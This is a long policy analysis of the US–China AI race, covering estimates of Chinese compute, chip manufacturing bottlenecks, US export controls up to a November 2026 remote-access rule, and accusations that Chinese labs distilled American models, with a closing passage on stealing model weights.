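ChinaTalk's article, from the spring of 2026, adds up four sources of Chinese compute:

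| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Reported cases and simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Makers' reports and estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, reported projects and simulation |

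The total is about 2.8 million, with a stated 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range comes from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends separately, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be nearer 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the individual ranges may be too narrow, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

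Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, independently got nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 0.8 million H100s if officials counted 8-bit calculations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

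The estimate of the American total is even rougher. Epoch AI estimated that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the time of ChinaTalk's count. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the same share applies to the 20 million, the United States had about 15 million. That is eight times the compute located in China and five times what Chinese companies could use when rented chips are included. Published ratios can therefore differ a good deal, even without counting errors, depending on whether they include rented chips.

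These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the leading designers had sold before.

### One Chinese site and its American counterpart

Satellite images can reduce the guesswork in estimating a single data centre's compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. AI servers use more than ten times as much power as typical servers in the same space, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. Cottier and Bye therefore counted the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could draw.

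One of the campus's three zones had too little cooling for AI work. The other two had four suitable buildings, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears on images of the fans, which show that the blades were turning. To estimate the number of chips from the power capacity, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

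Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The figure could be between 3% and 12%, counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's record of the largest sites shows that a Google data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Horinger reached about that size two years later. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest site would have about 5 million if the doubling continued. Chinese models are much less than two years behind, so the size of a country's biggest data centre is a poor guide to the quality of its best model. Developers can rent chips elsewhere and spread their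 work over several sites.

Company accounts show a similar imbalance in spending. Anthropic spends ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, though this compares a frontier company with two small ones. Epoch AI finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. Among large companies, Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the American figure may well include equipment for things other than AI, and Alibaba's may leave out rent for foreign chips.

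### Why chips spread more slowly than models

Advanced chips are harder to copy than a model's weights, which anyone with the right hardware can copy in hours. Copying a chip requires reproducing a chain of industries, and weakness in any one of them limits the output of the whole chain.

The chain begins with lithography, in which chipmakers print circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting light through a pattern. Finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030.

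Without newer lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older kind and expose the same layer of a chip several times. This works, but it is slow and expensive and gives coarser results. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030.

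A manufacturer with less dense circuits can make its chips larger, but then fewer of them work. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the share of good pieces, known as the yield, is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the piece. Suppose there is one defect for every 500 square millimetres. A piece of 665 square millimetres, about the size of each of the two in Huawei's 910C, would then have a yield of 26%. One of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 45%. Huawei chose two pieces of about 400 for its next chip, the Ascend 950, probably for this reason.

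Finally, a processor can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips joined to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. A handful of companies outside China, including Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, make nearly all of it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. For 2028 it estimates 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times. More Chinese memory will therefore help less than one might expect, because by 2028 Huawei's weaker processors will matter almost as much as its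 memory shortage.

### What Huawei produces

Huawei makes more AI chips than the supply of Chinese HBM alone would allow, because it also uses other memory. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in volume, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

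Huawei has depended on foreign suppliers for processors as well as memory. A teardown of its 910C found processors made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and is weaker than its predecessor on this measure. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and a system with 8,192 is due by the end of 2026. Linking more chips helps with some kinds of work, but messages between distant chips share crowded connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the system.

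In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. That is progress, since SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that DeepSeek served most of its output from Western hardware. But training is much harder to move to new chips than answering requests. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, the run failed even with help from Huawei engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

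Meituan, another Chinese company, best known for food delivery, claims to have gone further by training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, training on domestic chips is possible at a fairly large scale, but that would not establish how much extra time and money it takes. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It expects them to train on Chinese chips, at extra cost, when they have to.

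Huawei's own plans suggest that it will take a long time to match Nvidia. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200 that Nvidia shipped in late 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s that year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

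### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the first broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022, restricting chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these chips in the year before BIS restricted them too, according to ChinaTalk. The purchases gave them more computing power than they had obtained from the A100 in the two years before the controls.

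In October 2023 BIS set much stricter limits on how fast exported chips could do arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, including its branches abroad. Some exporters evidently read the rules differently, since BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

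The controls on HBM followed in December 2024. Chinese firms had anticipated them and stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, so the controls would take about two years to cause a shortage.

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have sorted every country into tiers with different licensing terms. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

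Policy then loosened for a time. In the summer of 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China. SemiAnalysis quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying this was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials. Sales did not resume immediately. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended in July, discussed in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, show no H20 sales in China. In September BIS extended its blacklists to companies owned by those already listed. It suspended that change for a year in November (Federal Register, 2025).

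The biggest concession came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has better memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That many would also have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total, but ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders by the spring and counted none.

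### Smuggling and rental

Smuggling is the least certain part of any estimate. For 2024, the central estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents, using a simulation that drew 200,000 times from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. ChinaTalk had raised its estimate from 240,000 after a single news story about an alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of chips to China.

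*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress around the same time that the company had broken no trade laws. $10 billion would buy 250,000 B300s at about $40,000 each, equivalent to some 625,000 H100s. The real number is probably lower, because smugglers charge a premium. Even 625,000 would fall within ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips and equal about 60% of its central estimate for rented chips.

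Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the newest American chips without importing any. ChinaTalk's central estimate puts rented compute at about one million H100-equivalents, which makes it the largest source of Chinese compute. Most of it is in South-East Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, also gives one million for 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

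Chinese developers seem able to use distant chips for large training runs. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can do this, because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but the chips exchange most of their data with each other, inside the building. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

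### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it would restrict this kind of remote access, and the rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

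BIS set the threshold for "significant" low, at 12 million units of what it calls total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B300, which is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, about 54,000, so the limit is around 760 H100s or 220 B300s in one data centre or a linked group. That is less than 1% of Horinger. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

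The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Washington has given up a system that covered nearly every country and now concentrates on China's routes around the older controls.

### Whether the controls work

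The strongest evidence that controls slow Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, that month but had not yet done so, and one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported similar pessimism across the industry.

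A longer interval between releases would add to the lag even if every new model were as good as before. If a developer releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every twelve months, its latest model is six months old on average, so the average lag grows by three months. A developer short of chips would probably also release weaker models, which would increase the lag further.

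The Reuters report calls for some caution because its sources are anonymous and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences that officials could grant. A source also attributed part of Z.ai's delay to American companies' defences against distillation, which are unrelated to chips. But the rental market did seem to react. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October.

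Critics of the controls point out that four years after the first restrictions, the best Chinese models are only months behind, and that scarcity has pushed their developers to use compute more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. SemiAnalysis describes similar efficiencies in how Chinese companies serve their users, such as using different machines to read a request and to write the answer. Huawei makes two versions of its Ascend 950 for this purpose.

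Critics also argue that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. As early as August 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive said that domestic firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Epoch AI takes part of this argument seriously, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix. Nvidia's software became so good in the same way.

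This argument looks weak for the next year or two, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already keeps Huawei from meeting demand. Extra demand cannot raise its output until CXMT makes more HBM. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so only part of the investment since then is a response to controls. Over a decade, the critics may be right, particularly about software.

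The executive's claim is hard to reconcile with the record. About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented, and many of the Chinese-made chips contained foreign parts. These figures support Chris McGuire's argument, in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. Controls have clearly limited how many chips China has, but their effect on its best models is much less clear, partly because enforcement was so loose that nobody has yet seen what strict enforcement would do.

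The November rule may provide that test, if officials enforce it. Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips, so the rule should delay its releases more than those of companies with large stocks of their own. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro fourteen weeks later, so the six-month interval presumably refers to bigger upgrades than K3.1 Pro. If its next big model appears early in 2027 and trails the frontier by no more than K3 did on private tests, the controls matter less than their supporters think. A gap of a year, while better-supplied rivals kept to their schedules, would be strong evidence that the controls work. Comparing companies is essential because American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which should slow all the companies being compared.

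Huawei's output in 2027 will also be informative. Once the foreign HBM is gone, production should fall towards what Chinese memory can support. If it keeps rising, teardowns of the new chips would show whether the memory was smuggled or came from faster progress at CXMT. A frontier-level model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with records that outsiders could check, would be strong evidence for the critics' view.

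Approved sales of the H200 could show whether export controls have been protecting Huawei from American competition. If Chinese companies drop their orders for Huawei's Ascend chips as soon as they can buy American ones, the controls have been sustaining demand for Ascend. Cloud companies have the most useful records, because they know who rents their chips. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

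## Investigations of copying: open release, distillation and theft

A follower that lacks chips can save part of the cost of training by starting from someone else's finished model. It can download weights that the developer has published, train its own model on the finished model's answers (distillation), or obtain stolen weights. Open releases are well documented because they are public. Most evidence of covert distillation comes from the companies that allege it, and there is little public evidence of stolen weights.

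### What a downloaded model contains

By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that no Western model family had as many. The count includes compressed copies and small add-on files, so it shows how easily people can adapt Qwen rather than how many new capabilities they have created. Some derivatives matter commercially. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, adapted a small Qwen model to write video captions, and its version was the site's most downloaded model in late 2025.

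According to Luong, adapting a finished model takes days, while training one takes months. Anyone who has the model's files can also read its design from them, measure the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and use it to train other models.

The files released with an open model leave out most of what the developer would need to train it again. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, its code, some of its training software and a description of how it collected data, but not the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The weights also contain no record of failed experiments. A state that downloads Kimi K3 would still need its own data, staff and chips to train a successor. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that people often confuse such "open-weight" releases with open-source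 ones, which let outsiders study how the developer built the system.

American companies benefit from Chinese releases too. The American start-up Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch, then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in early fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* uses this case to argue that American developers can lawfully learn from Chinese models but not from GPT or Claude, whose terms forbid it. Sequoia invests in AI companies that would gain from looser terms, but its description of the imbalance is fair.

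### Why developers publish weights, and why some stop

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights helps a company in this position because other firms can run the model on hardware they have already bought. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access through its own service. Luong adds that a popular release helps a new company attract staff, investors and customers, and that the Chinese government promotes open software to reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

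Companies have more reason to keep their models closed as training gets more expensive, because rivals can host a published model without having paid to train it. Some companies have become more open and others less so. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was "the path forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model. It then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. The Chinese company Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was becoming more closed.

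Beijing may also restrict releases. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options discussed ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

The draft that followed on 16 October is milder. It lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology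 would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A country that already runs Kimi or Qwen would therefore keep the models it has. But even simplified licensing would let Beijing delay or block the next release, so countries that depend on Chinese weights would face some of the same risk that Britain and Canada faced with American access.

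### How distillation works

In the original method, which Google researchers described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next word. Training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ P_teacher(w) · log P_student(w),

where the sum covers all possible next words w. A customer of a closed model usually can't see those probabilities. The customer sees only the word w* that the teacher chose, so training reduces

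L = −log P_student(w*).

The two quantities are the same when averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher. But a single answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so a student trained on answers needs more examples. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this second practice. An open-weight model exposes the probabilities, which makes it a more convenient teacher than a closed model of equal ability.

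To distill a model, a developer collects difficult questions, asks the teacher model to answer them, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's intermediate reasoning are especially valuable, which is partly why American companies hide most of that reasoning.

Reinforcement learning then follows fine-tuning. The model attempts tasks, receives a score and adjusts itself. It has to learn from its own attempts, so the teacher's answers cannot replace them. The teacher can score the attempts, but Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the strongest models are too expensive for this and would not help much. He expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

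### DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller students

DeepSeek ran the best-documented experiment on its own model. It used R1's answers to fine-tune several Qwen models and published the results, which Epoch AI compiled:

| Model | Parameters active at once (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
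| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest student kept 19%. The smallest still did well on MATH, where the problems are easier and more standard. Epoch AI considers such uneven results a reason not to judge distillation by one or two benchmarks.

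The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth as many parameters to store as its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion. They look almost the same size in the table because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it produces. The student therefore does nearly as much calculation per fragment as R1.

DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) also directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA, while the distilled version of the same model scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of that size in early 2025, learning from a stronger model worked much better than learning from its own attempts.

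A rival could not count on the same gains from distilling a closed American model. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and unlimited use of it, and the students had to match a model that DeepSeek had already built. No student in the table beat R1 on any of the three tests, though Interconnects notes that students sometimes surpass their teachers. An early version of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus model, probably in part because Anthropic had distilled it well.

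### The accusations of 2026

Complaints about DeepSeek began before it released R1. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. Three American companies complained publicly in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives about DeepSeek, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

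In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators, saying that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters).

The volumes are easier to compare in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, and the last column applies that range to all four companies:

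| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Possible volume (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290–720 |

For comparison, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens of this kind of data. Interconnects concludes that MiniMax's and Moonshot's traffic could meaningfully improve a model, but DeepSeek's would have had a negligible effect. This may understate the effect of DeepSeek's traffic, since Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens, which is the top of DeepSeek's range. But Anthropic says DeepSeek's requests included grading other answers and rewriting politically sensitive ones, so only part of the traffic would have taught a model to reason.

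This data is cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens from its Sonnet models. At that price, MiniMax's volume would have cost $2–5 million, less than 1% of the $619 million it raised when it listed its shares in January 2026.

The number of exchanges also overstates the number of training examples. US agencies later reported that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work. Such a tool can send dozens of requests to finish one task. Anthropic says it distinguished these campaigns from normal use by their volume, repetition and narrow focus, but it has not published the logs.

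Copying is hard to detect because each account's use can look normal. In the Alibaba case, 28.8 million exchanges spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for coordination between accounts instead of judging each one alone. The traffic reached Anthropic through resellers that mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

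### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US government repeated and widened the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

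The agencies list the American models that they say each company used, which makes the advisory unusually easy to check, and the dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. It names a dozen models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025. The dozen also include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, all after the period the agencies give. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3 and were careless with dates. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows anyone to download and learn from.

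The agencies are right that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves a lot out. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding the price of some purchased answers would change it little. The agencies don't estimate how much research those answers replaced, which matters more.

They recommend that American companies monitor unusual patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. Altered responses would also harm any legitimate customer flagged by mistake. Interconnects points out that companies can protect a model completely only by not selling open access to it. Few can afford to give up that business.

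### Replies from China and from American industry

China's commerce ministry had already replied to the White House's accusation that Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said the claims had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. That argument is fair if the model allegedly copied came out only weeks before the Chinese one, but not if it was an older model from the same American company.

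Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, dismissed the September advisory as smears. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the ministry had not answered the specific allegations by the following day, and none of the six companies was publicly known to have done so.

Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but promised nothing concrete. This account comes from an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

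American companies also disagree with one another. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow remedies against unlawful extraction (summarised in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). The White House makes a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation while condemning covert, large-scale campaigns.

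### What Chinese researchers published themselves

Better evidence that Chinese developers train on American outputs comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for its November investigation. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and building 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used American models in similar ways.

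These documents show that the practice is common, and this evidence doesn't depend on an American company's logs. They mostly describe small projects, though, and an academic paper about one Qwen model does not show how Alibaba trained its best model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 occasionally called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert attributes such misidentification to fine-tuning on Claude's answers. It could also come from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online, so by itself it is weak evidence of a covert distillation campaign.

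Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested systematically for distillation by checking whether models contradicted themselves about their identity and whether their answers closely resembled another model's. They found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, both open and closed, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

### How many months distillation saves

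Nobody has measured how much distillation has contributed to China's progress in AI. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models give reasoning training a good start but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. The White House memorandum of April 2026 conceded that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

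The lag formula gives a lag of roughly two to six months if distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by two-thirds. But the two-thirds figure is a guess based on patchy evidence, and it rests on the assumption that distillation copies every ability equally well.

The effect of copying is hard to judge in a single case such as Kimi K3. The three agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on the model, given the dates. Because of the American export order in June, Fable 5 was on sale for less than four weeks before Kimi K3 launched. That is enough time to collect answers and do some late fine-tuning, but too little to shape the main training run. Moonshot may well have done what the agencies describe and gained very little from it. It had much more time to use older Claude models, which the agencies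 also list.

MiniMax's behaviour suggests that it valued the newest teacher more highly than Lambert does. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers have struggled to use the latest ones. MiniMax may not have known whether the new model would help, but a company that pays a few million dollars for data doesn't need to be sure of the benefit.

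ByteDance is a useful comparison because it banned its staff from distilling rivals' models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. The test by Lee and colleagues is consistent with the ban. ByteDance has trailed much smaller Chinese companies on benchmarks, as one would expect if distillation helped those companies a lot. But ByteDance also has different products and priorities, so this one case can't show how much distillation helped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack data, while large technology firms can get it from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of such data, counts against that explanation.

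The developers' own complaints may be the best evidence that distillation saves time. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the clearest case, although the new limits on renting chips may partly explain it.

### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights captures all of its ability, whereas distillation recovers only part. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. That is far less data than Chinese hackers took in the stealth-fighter thefts, so file size alone would not stop a capable thief.

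Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Strongest attack the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
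| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

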